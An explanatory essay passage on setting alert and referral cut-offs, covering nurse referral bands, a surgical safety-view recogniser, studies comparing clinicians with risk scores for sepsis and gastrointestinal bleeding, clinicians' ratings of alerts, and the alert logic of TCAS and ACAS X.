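Suppose a hospital's software clears patients whose risk is below a lower cut-off, starts a standard response such as blood tests for those above an upper one, and refers everyone in between to a nurse. These are Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds, except that a nurse replaces the test and her time is not free.

Count all costs in needless responses. Let M be the cost of a miss and r the cost of the nurse's review, and let h and f be her hit rate and false-alarm rate. For a patient with risk p, the expected costs are

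clear: p × M

respond: 1 − p

refer: r + p × (1 − h) × M + (1 − p) × f.

The last line is the cost of the review itself, plus the cost of the ill patients the nurse misses and the well patients she treats needlessly. Referral has the lowest expected cost between these two cut-offs:

lower cut-off = (r + f) ÷ (h × M + f)

upper cut-off = (1 − f − r) ÷ [(1 − h) × M + 1 − f].

The table uses a miss that is 19 times as bad as a needless response.

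| Nurse's hit rate and false-alarm rate | Cost of a review | Risks to refer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.1 | 1.2% to 29% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.5 | 3.5% to 14% |
| 70% and 30% | 0.1 | 2.9% to 9.4% |

These bands surround 5%, the risk at which clearing a patient and responding have the same expected loss. Whether a patient is ill is most uncertain at a risk of 50%, but a patient at that risk should get the response immediately. A rule that refers cases based only on this uncertainty would send the nurse many of the wrong patients. If the loss from a review is more than about three-quarters of the loss from a needless response, the first nurse's band disappears, and the hospital is better off with a single cut-off.

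With the widest band for the example ward score, the software would refer 211 of 1,000 patients to the nurse, 11 of them ill. It would clear 775, including 2 who are ill, and start the response for 14, 7 of them ill. If the nurse has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% on the patients referred to her, the errors and reviews together would be as bad as about 105 needless responses, compared with 174 for responding to everyone above the original single cut-off.

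But the nurse might be much less accurate on these patients than on patients overall. The score separates ill from well patients with an AUC of 0.93 across the whole ward, but only about 0.75 within the band, because the band leaves out the easiest cases. If the nurse relies on similar evidence, she will be less accurate there too. If her hit rate on the referred patients is only 70% and her false-alarm rate is 30%, keeping the wide band raises the total cost to 185, which is worse than having no referrals. Hospitals should therefore measure the nurse's accuracy on the patients the rule would refer, since using her average over all patients will make the band too wide.

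Researchers have proposed rules for triaging patients with bleeding that refer uncertain cases to physicians. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) trained software to decide when to leave a diagnosis to clinicians. A learned rule can account for where people and software each tend to make mistakes, but it may work less well if it learns from cases unlike those it will be used on.

### Setting a cut-off to meet an error limit

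When nobody can quantify the consequences of errors, a designer can start from an error rate that seems tolerable. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, do this for software that monitors keyhole operations to remove the gallbladder. The most feared complication is an injury to the bile duct, usually because the surgeon has mistaken one structure for another. Before placing the first clip, surgeons are supposed to reach the "critical view of safety", which means clearing the area of fat and fibrous tissue, separating the lower third of the gallbladder from the tissue behind it, and seeing that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder.

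Each second, the software scores how likely the video is to meet all three requirements. It uses the lowest score from the last three seconds so that one odd frame has no effect. If that score reaches the cut-off, the software confirms the view. Otherwise, it prompts the surgeon to verify the view. The most serious error is confirming an inadequate view.

The videos came from 54 institutions in 24 countries. Three experts from a pool of 20 rated each video, and a view counted as adequate if a majority marked each requirement as met. The experts often disagreed. Of the 495 inadequate videos used for development, 135 (27%) were judged adequate by one of their three experts. Xiang and colleagues call these videos disputed.

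The usual way to limit false confirmations to 10% is to rank the inadequate development videos by score and set the cut-off so that only the top tenth exceed it. On 300 new videos, this kept the overall rate close to 10%, with 25 false confirmations among 238 inadequate videos. But the software confirmed 8 of the 39 disputed videos, or 21%, compared with 9% of the other inadequate videos. All eight lacked either the cleared area or the two clearly visible structures.

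This happens because software that has learned from experts gives high scores to videos that some experts would accept. Those are the inadequate videos most likely to pass the cut-off. Better software can make it worse. The overall error rate is

0.27 × disputed rate + 0.73 × rate for the others,

and the cut-off holds it at 10%. If an improvement halves the false confirmations among undisputed videos from 6% to 3%, the designer can lower the cut-off until the total is back at 10%, and the rate for disputed videos rises from 21% to 29%.

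Xiang and colleagues prove that this must happen when one recogniser is a less noisy version of another. The evidence from real recognisers is less clear. Across 11 development versions, the more accurate ones tended to confirm more disputed videos, but the correlation was too uncertain to rule out there being none. Xiang and colleagues ran two versions on the new videos, and the less accurate one confirmed more disputed videos.

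Their alternative starts with a very strict cut-off and lowers it one step at a time. At each step, they count the false confirmations among all inadequate videos, among the disputed ones, and within groups from the same country or equipment maker. They also count confirmations that came before the experts could see an adequate view. For each count, they calculate the chance of seeing so few errors if the real rate were 10%. If that chance is above 10% for any count, they stop and use the previous cut-off. For the 135 disputed videos, this rule allows at most 8 errors. Under the method's assumptions, a cut-off chosen this way has at least a 90% chance of keeping every error rate within the 10% limit.

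| Result on 300 new videos | Usual cut-off | Stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate videos confirmed | 25 of 238 | 7 of 238 |
| Disputed videos confirmed | 8 of 39 | 2 of 39 |
| Adequate videos confirmed at the right time | 22 of 62 | 6 of 62 |
| Confirmations of adequate videos, as a share of all confirmations | 29 of 54 | 8 of 15 |

The stricter cut-off kept the false-alarm rate among the disputed videos below 10%, although 39 videos are too few to establish that the real rate is that low. But it also meant that the software confirmed only 15 of the 300 videos, leaving the surgeon to verify the other 285. Nearly half of the confirmations were still wrong with either cut-off, because the limit applies to the false-alarm rate and most videos in the test were inadequate.

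Even with the stricter cut-off, the software gave 7 false confirmations and only 6 correct ones at the right time. It could benefit surgeons only if a correct confirmation helps more than a false one harms. That is hard to believe, because a surgeon who already has to verify the view gains little from a correct confirmation, while a false one might contribute to an injury. Xiang and colleagues do not claim the software is ready for clinical use, and no surgeon used it in the study. They note that constant requests to verify could cause alarm fatigue.

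Raising the cut-off only for videos on which experts were predicted to disagree was meant to rescue more of the adequate videos, but it made the results worse. The predicted disagreement separated adequate from disputed videos with an AUC of only 0.63. Any referral rule that depends on recognising difficult cases could have the same problem, because the software may assign high confidence to some cases that divide experts.

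Like the cut-off it replaces, the stricter one is fixed at the same value for every video, and somebody still has to choose the limit. Xiang and colleagues consider 10% lax for a check before clipping. To certify a limit of 1%, they would have needed at least 230 disputed videos in the development set, even with no false confirmations among them.

### The cases left for the person

Referral changes which cases a person sees. A nurse who used to assess every patient and now sees only those in the middle band will probably have a lower hit rate, even if her skill is unchanged. A fair comparison of her accuracy before and after the change would use similar patients.

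One condition of the baggage experiment used a version of the same arrangement, in which the system removed the images it classed as safe and showed people only those it classed as dangerous. At 90% reliability, participants trusted this arrangement most and were most willing to rely on it. Suppose 30 of every 100 bags contain a threat, as in the experiment, and the system has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. The screener then sees 34 bags, 27 of them with a threat, so the share of dangerous bags she sees rises from 30% to 79%. She cannot catch the other 3 threats because the system has removed them.

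*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* cites earlier automation research that found fewer operators end up responsible for more difficult final decisions. A hospital that refers only uncertain cases to its nurses should therefore allow them more time per case than they needed when they also handled the obvious ones.

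## Clinicians compared with score cut-offs

The number of patients a hospital should refer to its clinicians depends on how well the clinicians judge those patients compared with the score. Psychologists have compared human predictions with formulas since the 1920s, and the formulas have nearly always done as well or better. Doctors compared more favourably in two recent studies in emergency departments.

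### The record in favour of formulas

Grove and Meehl trace the comparison back to a 1928 study of 3,000 prisoners paroled in Illinois (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996). The sociologist Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts, and *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* gives the results for two of them. When they forecast that a parole would succeed, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the count. When they forecast failure, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the count. The psychiatrists could also leave difficult cases undecided, while the count produced a forecast for every prisoner.

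The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered between 16 and 20 comparisons of this kind in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the clinicians or better. Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie because its statistics were inflated. The formulas were often very simple. In one of Meehl's examples, a clerk predicted the grades of first-year students at Minnesota from their high school rank and one aptitude test. Counsellors predicted the same grades using those two figures, an interview with the student, a personality inventory and an eight-page questionnaire. For women, both sets of predictions correlated at about 0.7 with the real grades. For men, the correlation was 0.45 for the clerk and 0.35 for the counsellors.

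Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl returned to the subject in *Science* in 1989. Grove, Zald and colleagues analysed 136 studies of health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Grove and Meehl, summarising the same studies, counted 64 in which the formula was clearly better, 64 in which the two were about equal and 8 in which the clinicians were clearly better. They called a difference clear if it was at least as large as the gap between getting 50% and 60% of predictions right. The eight studies that favoured clinicians had nothing obvious in common, and the clinicians' training and experience made little difference.

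Some of the formulas were a single measurement with a fixed cut-off. Formulas that gave each input a fitted weight did best, and plain sums did less well. Most hospital scores that add up points, such as NEWS2, are closer to plain sums.

Clinicians had at least as much information as the formula in all 136 studies, and more in most of them. This extra information was not enough, though it is the usual defence of clinicians. Another of Meehl's examples suggests that clinicians can notice the right things but combine them badly. Skilled readers of case files rated various details of a first interview and also forecast how much progress each client would make. Their forecasts were no better than chance, but a crude index built from their ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with progress in a fresh sample.

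A 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia fits the same explanation. For it, a psychologist built a scale from 30 items, many of them impressions of the sort psychiatrists form daily. By Grove and Meehl's figures, the scale correctly predicted the outcome for roughly 81% of 343 patients, while the psychiatrists did so for 45%. A nurse's impression of a patient might likewise be more useful as an input to a sepsis score than as an alternative to it.

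Seeing a formula's prediction does not necessarily make people as accurate as the formula. In a study of 543 students, 11 of 14 counsellors predicted grades less accurately than a formula did. When counsellors saw the formula's prediction before making their own, they still tended to be less accurate than it was, although the evidence was borderline. Similarly, Bartlett and McCarley's participants did worse with an accurate aid than the aid did alone.

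It is less clear how far this record applies to emergency medicine. Nearly all of the studies in Meehl's book predicted success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis, which depend partly on events that have not happened yet. A doctor deciding whether a patient has sepsis is judging something already under way in the patient in front of her. The later collection did include medical diagnosis, and Grove and Meehl found no field in which clinicians were reliably better. They also argue that a tie should count in favour of the formula because formulas are cheaper. That makes sense when the formula replaces a paid judge, but in an emergency department a doctor will examine the patient anyway.

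### Sepsis in the first fifteen minutes

In *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (2024), Knack, Scott and colleagues asked emergency doctors at an American city hospital to rate how likely a patient was to have sepsis, from 0 to 100. The doctors rated each patient 15 minutes after arrival and again at 60 minutes. The study covered 2,484 encounters and 59 senior doctors between September 2020 and May 2022. All the patients were critically ill, and the researchers excluded injuries, transfers from other hospitals and cases with an obvious diagnosis. Of these patients, 275 (11%) had a diagnosis of sepsis when they left hospital.

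The researchers compared the doctors' ratings with four standard scores (SIRS, SOFA, qSOFA and MEWS), which award points for abnormal signs and test results. They also fitted a logistic regression model to the hospital's data. At 15 minutes, the AUC was 0.90 for the doctors, 0.84 for the fitted model and 0.66 to 0.67 for the four scores. The results at 60 minutes were similar.

These figures compare discrimination, not performance at the cut-off a hospital would use. The table roughly converts them into performance at one cut-off for each method, set to catch 88 of the 110 septic patients in every 1,000. The conversion assumes bell curves of equal width.

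| Method | AUC | False alarms per 1,000 patients | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' ratings | 0.90 | 148 | 37% |
| Fitted model | 0.84 | 255 | 26% |
| Standard score | 0.67 | 522 | 14% |

The real ratings did not follow such neat curves. *Gestalt is better than decision tools for identifying sepsis* (Morgenstern, 2024) reports a median rating of 81 for patients with sepsis and 8 for the others. Still, the table shows how much the differences in AUC could matter on a busy day.

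Morgenstern, a physician who admits to disliking decision tools, points out that the doctors never had to say at what rating they would treat. For some calculations, the researchers counted any rating above 50 as a diagnosis of sepsis. The doctors evidently treated at much lower ratings, since ten patients they rated low left hospital with a sepsis diagnosis, and all ten had received antibiotics in the emergency department. That is reassuring for those ten, but giving antibiotics at low ratings also means treating people who don't have sepsis, and the AUC does not show how many. The study therefore gives strong evidence that the doctors could rank patients well, but much weaker evidence that their threshold for treatment was better than a well-chosen cut-off on the model.

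The four scores were at a disadvantage because much of the data they need was missing. At 15 minutes, the records held enough information to calculate qSOFA for every patient, but MEWS for only 59%, SIRS for 7% and the full SOFA for 2%. A hospital choosing a tool for the first 15 minutes has good reason to count this against a score, because staff can't use a score they can't yet calculate. But the study was not a fair test of SOFA with complete data. Missing data can't fully explain the results, because qSOFA did no better than the others. The coarseness of the scores can't explain much either, because the example ward score's AUC fell by only 0.03 when three cut-offs reduced it to four levels.

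Morgenstern also objects to the comparison because SIRS and SOFA do not diagnose sepsis by themselves. The definition of sepsis also requires a clinician to judge that the patient has an infection. The doctors in the study could make that judgement, which the scores left out.

The fitted model came closer to the doctors' performance than the four scores did. The researchers fitted it on 80% of the data and tested it on the remaining 20%, which would contain about 55 patients with sepsis. An AUC from so few septic patients is normally uncertain by 0.06 or 0.07 in either direction, a wider margin than the published interval of 0.82 to 0.87. The doctors' lead over the model is therefore much less certain than their lead over the four scores. The model was also a logistic regression, a far simpler method than the neural network behind COMPOSER, so there is no reason to treat its AUC of 0.84 as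 the best that software can do.

The choice of outcome could have biased the results in either direction. Morgenstern thinks it made the doctors look worse than they were, because some patients probably developed sepsis later in their stay. For example, a patient may arrive with a blocked blood supply to the bowel and have no infection until the third day. But the choice could also have made the doctors look better. If a doctor records a suspicion of sepsis at 15 minutes and starts treatment, her colleagues may be more likely to give that diagnosis at discharge, whether or not it is right, which would make her early judgement look more accurate than it was. Discharge codes are the kind of outcome that one of the Michigan researchers criticised in Epic's own analysis of its sepsis model.

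The results may not apply to other places or other patients. The study took place in one four-bed resuscitation area with fast laboratory results, and senior doctors gave 94% of the ratings. Being asked about sepsis could also have prompted them to think of it. Most importantly, every patient was so obviously ill that a doctor was already at the bedside, whereas an automatic alert is most useful for a patient nobody is looking at. Morgenstern thinks the harder cases are people who arrive with unusual symptoms and become much sicker over the next day. He considers it possible but unproven that software could help with them.

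### Admitting patients with internal bleeding

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, compared the Glasgow-Blatchford Score with emergency doctors' actual decisions about whether to admit patients. They studied 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with sudden bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The score adds up points for nine facts about a patient, including blood pressure, haemoglobin, fainting and liver disease. It runs from 0 to 23, and guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

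The researchers counted an admission as necessary if the patient had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They also counted patients whom the doctor sent home but who were back in hospital within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes, and the doctors admitted 86%. The last two columns of the table give the results per 1,000 patients.

| Who is admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients missed | Needless admissions |
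|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide | 99% | 24% | 4 | 441 |
| Score above 0 | 99% | 19% | 4 | 470 |
| Score above 1 | 98% | 33% | 8 | 389 |
| Score above 2 | 97% | 43% | 13 | 331 |
| Score above 7 | 73% | 84% | 113 | 93 |

The doctors made the right decision for 55% of patients. Admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right for 79%, the highest share for any cut-off. But accuracy gives equal weight to missed patients and needless admissions. Raising the cut-off from 2 to 7 avoids 238 needless admissions but misses 100 more patients, so it is an improvement only if a miss is less than about 2.4 times as bad as a needless admission. Few doctors would accept that weighting for a potentially fatal condition.

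Discrimination gives a fairer comparison. The doctors' d′ was about 1.6 (it could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 1.9, because their sensitivity is a rounded figure), and the score's was between 1.5 and 1.7, depending on the cut-off. The doctors and the score were therefore about equally good at telling patients apart, and the doctors' low accuracy came mainly from a low criterion for admission. If the hospitals had followed the guidelines and admitted only patients with scores above 1, they would have avoided about 52 needless admissions per 1,000 patients and missed about 4 more patients. That exchange is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 13 times as bad as a needless admission. Some of the admissions counted as needless may also have had good reasons that the outcome measure did not cover, such as a second illness or nobody at home to help.

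Doctors may have beaten the sepsis scores and matched the bleeding score largely because the bleeding score was better. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score had a d′ of about 1.6 for bleeding, while the four sepsis scores had a d′ of about 0.6. The doctors' performance differed far less between the studies. Their d′ was about 1.6 for bleeding, and their AUC of 0.90 for sepsis corresponds to a d′ of about 1.8, assuming bell curves of equal width. This is only a loose comparison because the tasks were different.

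### Whether doctors see something the score leaves out

Doctors and a score can have the same d′ but rely on different evidence, in which case a hospital could make better decisions by combining the two. Alur and colleagues designed a test for this.

The test begins with patients with identical values for all nine inputs. Any formula that uses only these inputs gives them all the same score. If the doctors' decisions still predict which of them will have a bad outcome, the doctors must be using other evidence. Suppose there are 100 such patients, 20 of whom need to be in hospital, and a doctor sends 30 home. If she knows nothing beyond the nine inputs, about 6 of those 30 will have needed admission. If only 1 did, she has probably used evidence that the inputs don't capture.

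In practice there are too few identical patients. The 2,893 patients in this step fell into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. The results suggested that the doctors had extra information, but could not show which patients it helped. With 669 separate tests at the usual 5% level, about 33 would look significant by chance, and a correction strict enough to prevent this would leave very little power to find a real effect.

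The researchers then grouped patients by total score, which gave much larger groups. The doctors' decisions predicted outcomes at most scores, including scores just above and below the recommended cut-off for admission. This shows that the doctors knew something the total score leaves out, although a better formula with the same nine inputs might have captured it.

To rule out at least the simpler formulas, they used software to sort patients into groups that no small decision tree could usefully divide any further. A small tree here means one that asks at most three yes-or-no questions about the nine inputs and the total score. In formal terms, patients in a group are indistinguishable if

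|covariance of f and the outcome within the group| ≤ α

for every such tree f, where α is a small number. This produced seven groups. The researchers then checked the doctors' decisions on 724 patients whom they had kept out of the earlier steps. In most of the groups, the decisions were still correlated with the outcomes. In the group at highest risk there was nothing to test, because the doctors had admitted everyone.

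Doctors probably did see something that the score leaves out, but there is another possible explanation. One of the bad outcomes is an urgent procedure in hospital, which is much more likely once a patient has been admitted. If two identical patients had bleeding that would stop by itself, the one in hospital might have a procedure anyway, while the one at home would not. Admission would then seem to predict the outcome even if doctors admitted patients at random. Alur and colleagues think this problem is much reduced in their data, because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on procedures, and because they could see which discharged patients came back. These are good reasons to expect a smaller bias, but some bias remains.

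The doctors' decisions did little to improve the overall accuracy of risk predictions. The researchers first predicted each patient's risk from the group average alone, then added the doctor's decision. They measured error as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which was 1 for a bad outcome and 0 otherwise. Adding the doctor's decision lowered this error from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

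This result is weaker evidence against the doctors than it sounds, because squared error responds very little to information of this kind. Alur and colleagues prove that using the doctor's decision within a group lowers the squared error by at least

4 × (covariance of decision and outcome)²

compared with any of the trees, apart from an allowance of 2α. In the example of 100 identical patients, 19 of the 20 who needed admission got it, so the covariance is 0.19 − 0.20 × 0.70, or 0.05. The guaranteed reduction is 0.01, and the actual one is about 0.012, from 0.160 to 0.148. A doctor who makes one mistake where chance would produce six therefore reduces the squared error by only about 7%. The reduction in the real data was between 5% and 6%. The 95% confidence intervals were about 0.03 wide, four times the size of the improvement, so a test on 724 patients could easily have missed a real benefit.

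### Two ways to share the decisions

A hospital can also use the seven groups to divide decisions simply between a fixed rule and its doctors. For each group, it can admit everyone, send everyone home or let the doctor decide, which makes 2,187 (3⁷) possible policies. Alur and colleagues calculated how each policy would have performed on the 724 patients and highlighted two.

| Policy | Decisions made by the rule | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
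|---|---|---|---|
| Rule admits the highest-risk group, doctors decide the rest | 7.6% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Doctors decide in one group only | 86% | 97.4% | 53.6% |

Automatically admitting the highest-risk group, whose predicted risk is at least 90%, would have changed nothing for these patients, because the doctors admitted all of them anyway. It would guard against the rare occasion when a tired or distracted doctor sends such a patient home. It would also cause almost no unnecessary admissions, since hardly anyone in that group should go home.

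Leaving the doctors to decide in only one group would save far more of their time. They would keep the group in which their judgement added the most, and the rule would handle the other six. Compared with letting doctors decide everything, this would avoid about 136 needless admissions per 1,000 patients and miss about 10 more people who needed care. Alur and colleagues warn that it may be unsuitable for real use, because guidelines call for a sensitivity of at least 99%. (In these hospitals, the cut-off that the guidelines recommend also fell slightly short, at 98%.)

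It is also doubtful whether this policy is better than a plain cut-off. Admitting everyone with a score above 2 had a sensitivity of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 57% across all 3,617 patients, and it would need no decisions from doctors. The mixed policy's small advantage might disappear with new patients, because the researchers chose it after comparing 2,187 policies on the same 724 people, and among that many policies a few will look good partly by luck.

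### Doctors' ratings of alerts

Doctors can also judge the alerts themselves. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, built a system that looks for unusual treatment decisions after heart surgery. The software used past records to estimate how likely doctors were to order each test or medicine for a patient in a given condition. A decision's score was one minus that probability, so decisions that doctors rarely made for similar patients scored close to 1. The system raised an alert only if a decision looked unusual on two successive days.

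The researchers selected 222 alerts from patients treated in 2005 and 2006, and 15 doctors rated them, three to each alert. By majority vote, the doctors judged 55% of the alerts useful, including 66% of those for missing laboratory tests, 49% of those for medicines that the patient should perhaps have stopped taking and 40% of those for missing medicines. The researchers compare these figures favourably with the high override rates for drug alerts in use. That comparison favours the system, because the doctors were reading old cases with no patients waiting, and the researchers had deliberately chosen more of the high-scoring alerts.

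The doctors considered 25% of the lowest-scoring alerts useful, compared with 66% of the highest-scoring. A hospital could therefore increase the proportion of useful alerts by raising the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.8 would keep 99 of the 222 alerts, including 66 useful ones, but it would discard another 55 that the doctors also considered useful.

In two of the rejected alerts, the software missed something the doctors knew. One alert recommended heparin, which prevents blood clots, for a patient two days after heart surgery. Most such patients receive it, but this one had gone back to the operating theatre because of persistent bleeding, which heparin could have made worse. Only the doctors' written notes mentioned the second operation, and the software could not read them. The other alert recommended stopping warfarin, another anti-clotting drug, because a blood test showed that the patient's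 blood was clotting slowly. But the patient had a mechanical heart valve, and for such patients the result was not high enough to justify stopping the drug. Software that reads clinical notes might have avoided the heparin mistake, so doctors' advantage in such cases could shrink as hospitals give their systems more of the record. To avoid the warfarin mistake, the software would have needed to interpret the test result differently for a patient with a mechanical valve.

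### When clinicians disagree

The majority votes conceal a lot of disagreement. Depending on the pair, two doctors who rated the same alerts gave the same answer between 59% and 80% of the time, and they would have agreed on about half by chance. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.18 to 0.60 for these pairs. A typical pair agreed on about 70% of alerts, which implies that the three doctors split two to one on roughly 45% of them. A different panel could have reached the opposite majority decision on many of those split alerts.

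*Simulated case management of home telemonitoring* reports similar disagreement among clinicians who decided whether alerts from patients monitored at home needed action. Kappa was 0.33 in one arm of the experiment and 0.31 in the other. In the first arm, the eight clinicians called for action on about half of the alerts, but when one clinician called for action, a colleague agreed only about two-thirds of the time.

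Low agreement between clinicians does not show that they are bad at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones, although a fixed cut-off is more consistent because it always treats the same score the same way. Suppose two nurses assess the 1,000 patients in the example ward. They see the same evidence and both have a d′ of 2.1, but one has a low criterion and flags 214 patients, while the other has a high criterion and flags 31. The first nurse flags everyone the second flags, so they disagree about 183 patients, and their kappa is only 0.21. All of this disagreement comes from their criteria, so the hospital could remove it by deciding how bad a miss is compared with a needless check, without replacing either nurse's judgement.

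If the nurses instead disagreed because they noticed different things, a shared criterion would not help much, but combining their opinions might. A hospital can find out which kind of disagreement it has by asking nurses for ratings on a scale, as Knack and colleagues did, instead of a yes or no. Nurses who differ only in their criteria will rank the patients in the same order.

Differences in how doctors use a rating scale can also distort comparisons with a score. If one doctor's rating of 40 means the same as another's 60, pooling their ratings can put patients in the wrong order even when each doctor ranked their own patients correctly. The sepsis study pooled ratings from 59 doctors, so its AUC of 0.90 may understate how well a typical doctor could rank their own patients.

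## Cockpit collision alerts: fixed time limits and cost-based logic

An emergency doctor can spend 15 minutes forming a view of a patient, but a pilot may have only 25 seconds to avoid another aircraft. Engineers therefore have to weigh most of the trade-offs when they design the alert. The designers of TCAS set fixed limits on time and distance. For its successor, ACAS X, they assigned a cost to each bad outcome and had a computer work out when an alert does more good than harm.

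### From distance to advisory

Tau is the distance between two aircraft divided by their closing speed. If they are 2 nautical miles apart and closing at 360 knots, or a tenth of a nautical mile per second, tau is 20 seconds.

The alerts a crew receives at a tau of 20 seconds depend on altitude. Slides from the FAA give limits for a traffic advisory that range from 20 to 48 seconds, with longer limits at higher altitudes. At 8,000 feet, where the limits are 40 seconds for a traffic advisory and 25 seconds for a resolution advisory, the crew would already have had both. In the lowest band, a tau of 20 seconds would only just produce a traffic advisory, and TCAS gives no resolution advisories there. The other aircraft must also be close in altitude. For a traffic advisory, it must be within 850 or 1,200 feet, or on course to reach the same altitude within the time limit.

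A traffic advisory only prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft, while a resolution advisory gives them instructions for avoiding it. The most forceful resolution advisories call for a climb or descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute, which TCAS can raise to 2,500. Milder ones require the pilot to level off, or only to keep the vertical speed within a limit.

Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give an example in which TCAS requires a vertical gap of 400 feet. A descent would leave a larger gap than a climb, so the software tests four advisories, from mildest to strongest: limit the climb to 500 feet per minute, stop climbing, descend at 1,500 feet per minute, and descend at 2,500 feet per minute. TCAS issues the third because it is the mildest that leaves the required gap.

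A level aircraft that gets an order to descend 25 seconds before closest approach will be about 460 feet lower by then if the pilot reacts after the assumed five seconds and then changes the vertical speed at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. If the pilot takes ten seconds to react, the aircraft will be only about 340 feet lower.

### Slow closure and straight lines

Time alone is a poor guide to collision risk when two aircraft are on nearly parallel tracks. If they are half a nautical mile apart and closing at 20 knots, tau is 90 seconds, well above every time limit, yet a slight turn by either pilot could bring them together within seconds. TCAS therefore also has a distance limit, between 0.3 and 1.3 nautical miles for traffic advisories. An aircraft inside that distance passes the range test whatever its closing speed.

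Just outside the limit, TCAS uses a shortened time that allows for a sudden turn towards it. Kuchar (2006), in *Evaluation of Proposed Changes to the ACAS Modified Tau Calculation*, gives the formula:

modified tau = (distance² − distance limit²) ÷ (distance × closing speed).

An aircraft 1.3 nautical miles away and closing at 60 knots has an ordinary tau of 78 seconds, but with a distance limit of 1.1 nautical miles, its modified tau is 22 seconds.

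The formula is a rough approximation, and in some slow encounters it underestimates the time to a collision by more than 20 seconds. TCAS may then predict that the aircraft will cross in altitude when one will be well above the other, and send the crew the wrong way. Kuchar tested two formulas that were more accurate, using 200,000 simulated encounters for each combination of conditions. Against aircraft without TCAS, both did much better in the highest altitude band, where slow encounters were common in the simulation, but worse in three of the other four bands. The highest band counted for only 0.4% of the total, so overall they slightly increased the risk of a near collision, and Kuchar did not recommend adopting them. When an engineer proposed a similar change in 1998, one concern was that it could interact badly with other parts of TCAS.

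A more common problem is that TCAS projects both aircraft along straight lines. Suppose an airliner near 8,000 feet is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and is cleared to level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft. With 250 feet left to climb, it is 1,250 feet below the other aircraft and at that rate would reach its altitude in 25 seconds. If the two are also 25 seconds apart horizontally, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, although the pilot was about to level off. The reference article *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* explains that the software takes no account of clearances or pilots' intentions.

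Engineers have tried several times to reduce these nuisance alerts. According to the FAA's booklet, a 1993 version was mainly intended to do this, and it dealt with alerts at low altitudes and during level-offs. The next version added a filter that withholds an advisory if the aircraft will pass far enough to one side.

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that over 80% of TCAS alerts in the United States occur during normal operations. In busy areas around airports, 51% came from aircraft that were correctly passing 500 feet apart under visual rules. Another 15% came from airport traffic patterns, 12% from approaches to parallel runways and 6% from aircraft that controllers were keeping 1,000 feet apart. Changing the rules is also slow. The latest version of TCAS contained only a few changes but took nearly six years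 to develop and validate.

### Costs instead of time limits

The FAA began formal research on ACAS X in 2009. For climb and descend advisories, the software describes an encounter with five quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and any advisory already in force. Engineers assign by far the largest cost to a near collision and smaller costs to issuing an advisory, strengthening it or reversing its direction.

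A computer uses these costs to find the best action in every situation. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, set out the calculation. If J(s) is the lowest expected cost from situation s onwards, then

J(s) = the minimum over actions a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)].

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of taking action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next situation will be s′. The probabilities allow for random manoeuvres by the other aircraft and, in later versions, for differences in how quickly the pilot reacts. The computer uses dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of closest approach, when the outcome is certain, and works backwards one step at a time.

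The calculation includes the option of waiting, which the formula for a single cut-off leaves out. Suppose a collision is 100 times as bad as an alert. The chance of a collision is 2% if the crew never gets an alert and 0.1% if they get one now. If the software waits five seconds instead, nine times out of ten the other aircraft will turn out to be harmless. Otherwise the risk will have risen to 20%, and an alert at that point would still reduce it to 2%.

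| Choice | Chance of an alert | Chance of a collision | Expected cost, in alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never alert | 0% | 2% | 2.0 |
| Alert now | 100% | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| Wait, then alert if still needed | 10% | 0.2% | 0.3 |

If the only options were to alert now or never, the software should alert now. It can also wait, which avoids nine alerts in ten but doubles the chance of a collision. Waiting is better unless a collision is more than 900 times as bad as an alert.

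Kochenderfer and colleagues also consider a simpler rule that alerts whenever the probability of a collision passes a fixed value. They think it may perform well but will not always give the best result. They describe an extreme case in which a collision is certain without an alert, an alert now might fail, and an alert one step later is sure to work. Any rule based only on the current probability would then alert too soon. They also prove that if the model is right and the calculation fine enough, no rule with the same alert rate can have fewer near collisions than the cost-based logic.

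The result is a large table that lists the expected cost of every action in every situation. A simplified version from 2010 had 2.14 million situations, and a desktop computer could solve it in seconds. On the aircraft, the software only has to look up the costs and choose the action with the lowest cost.

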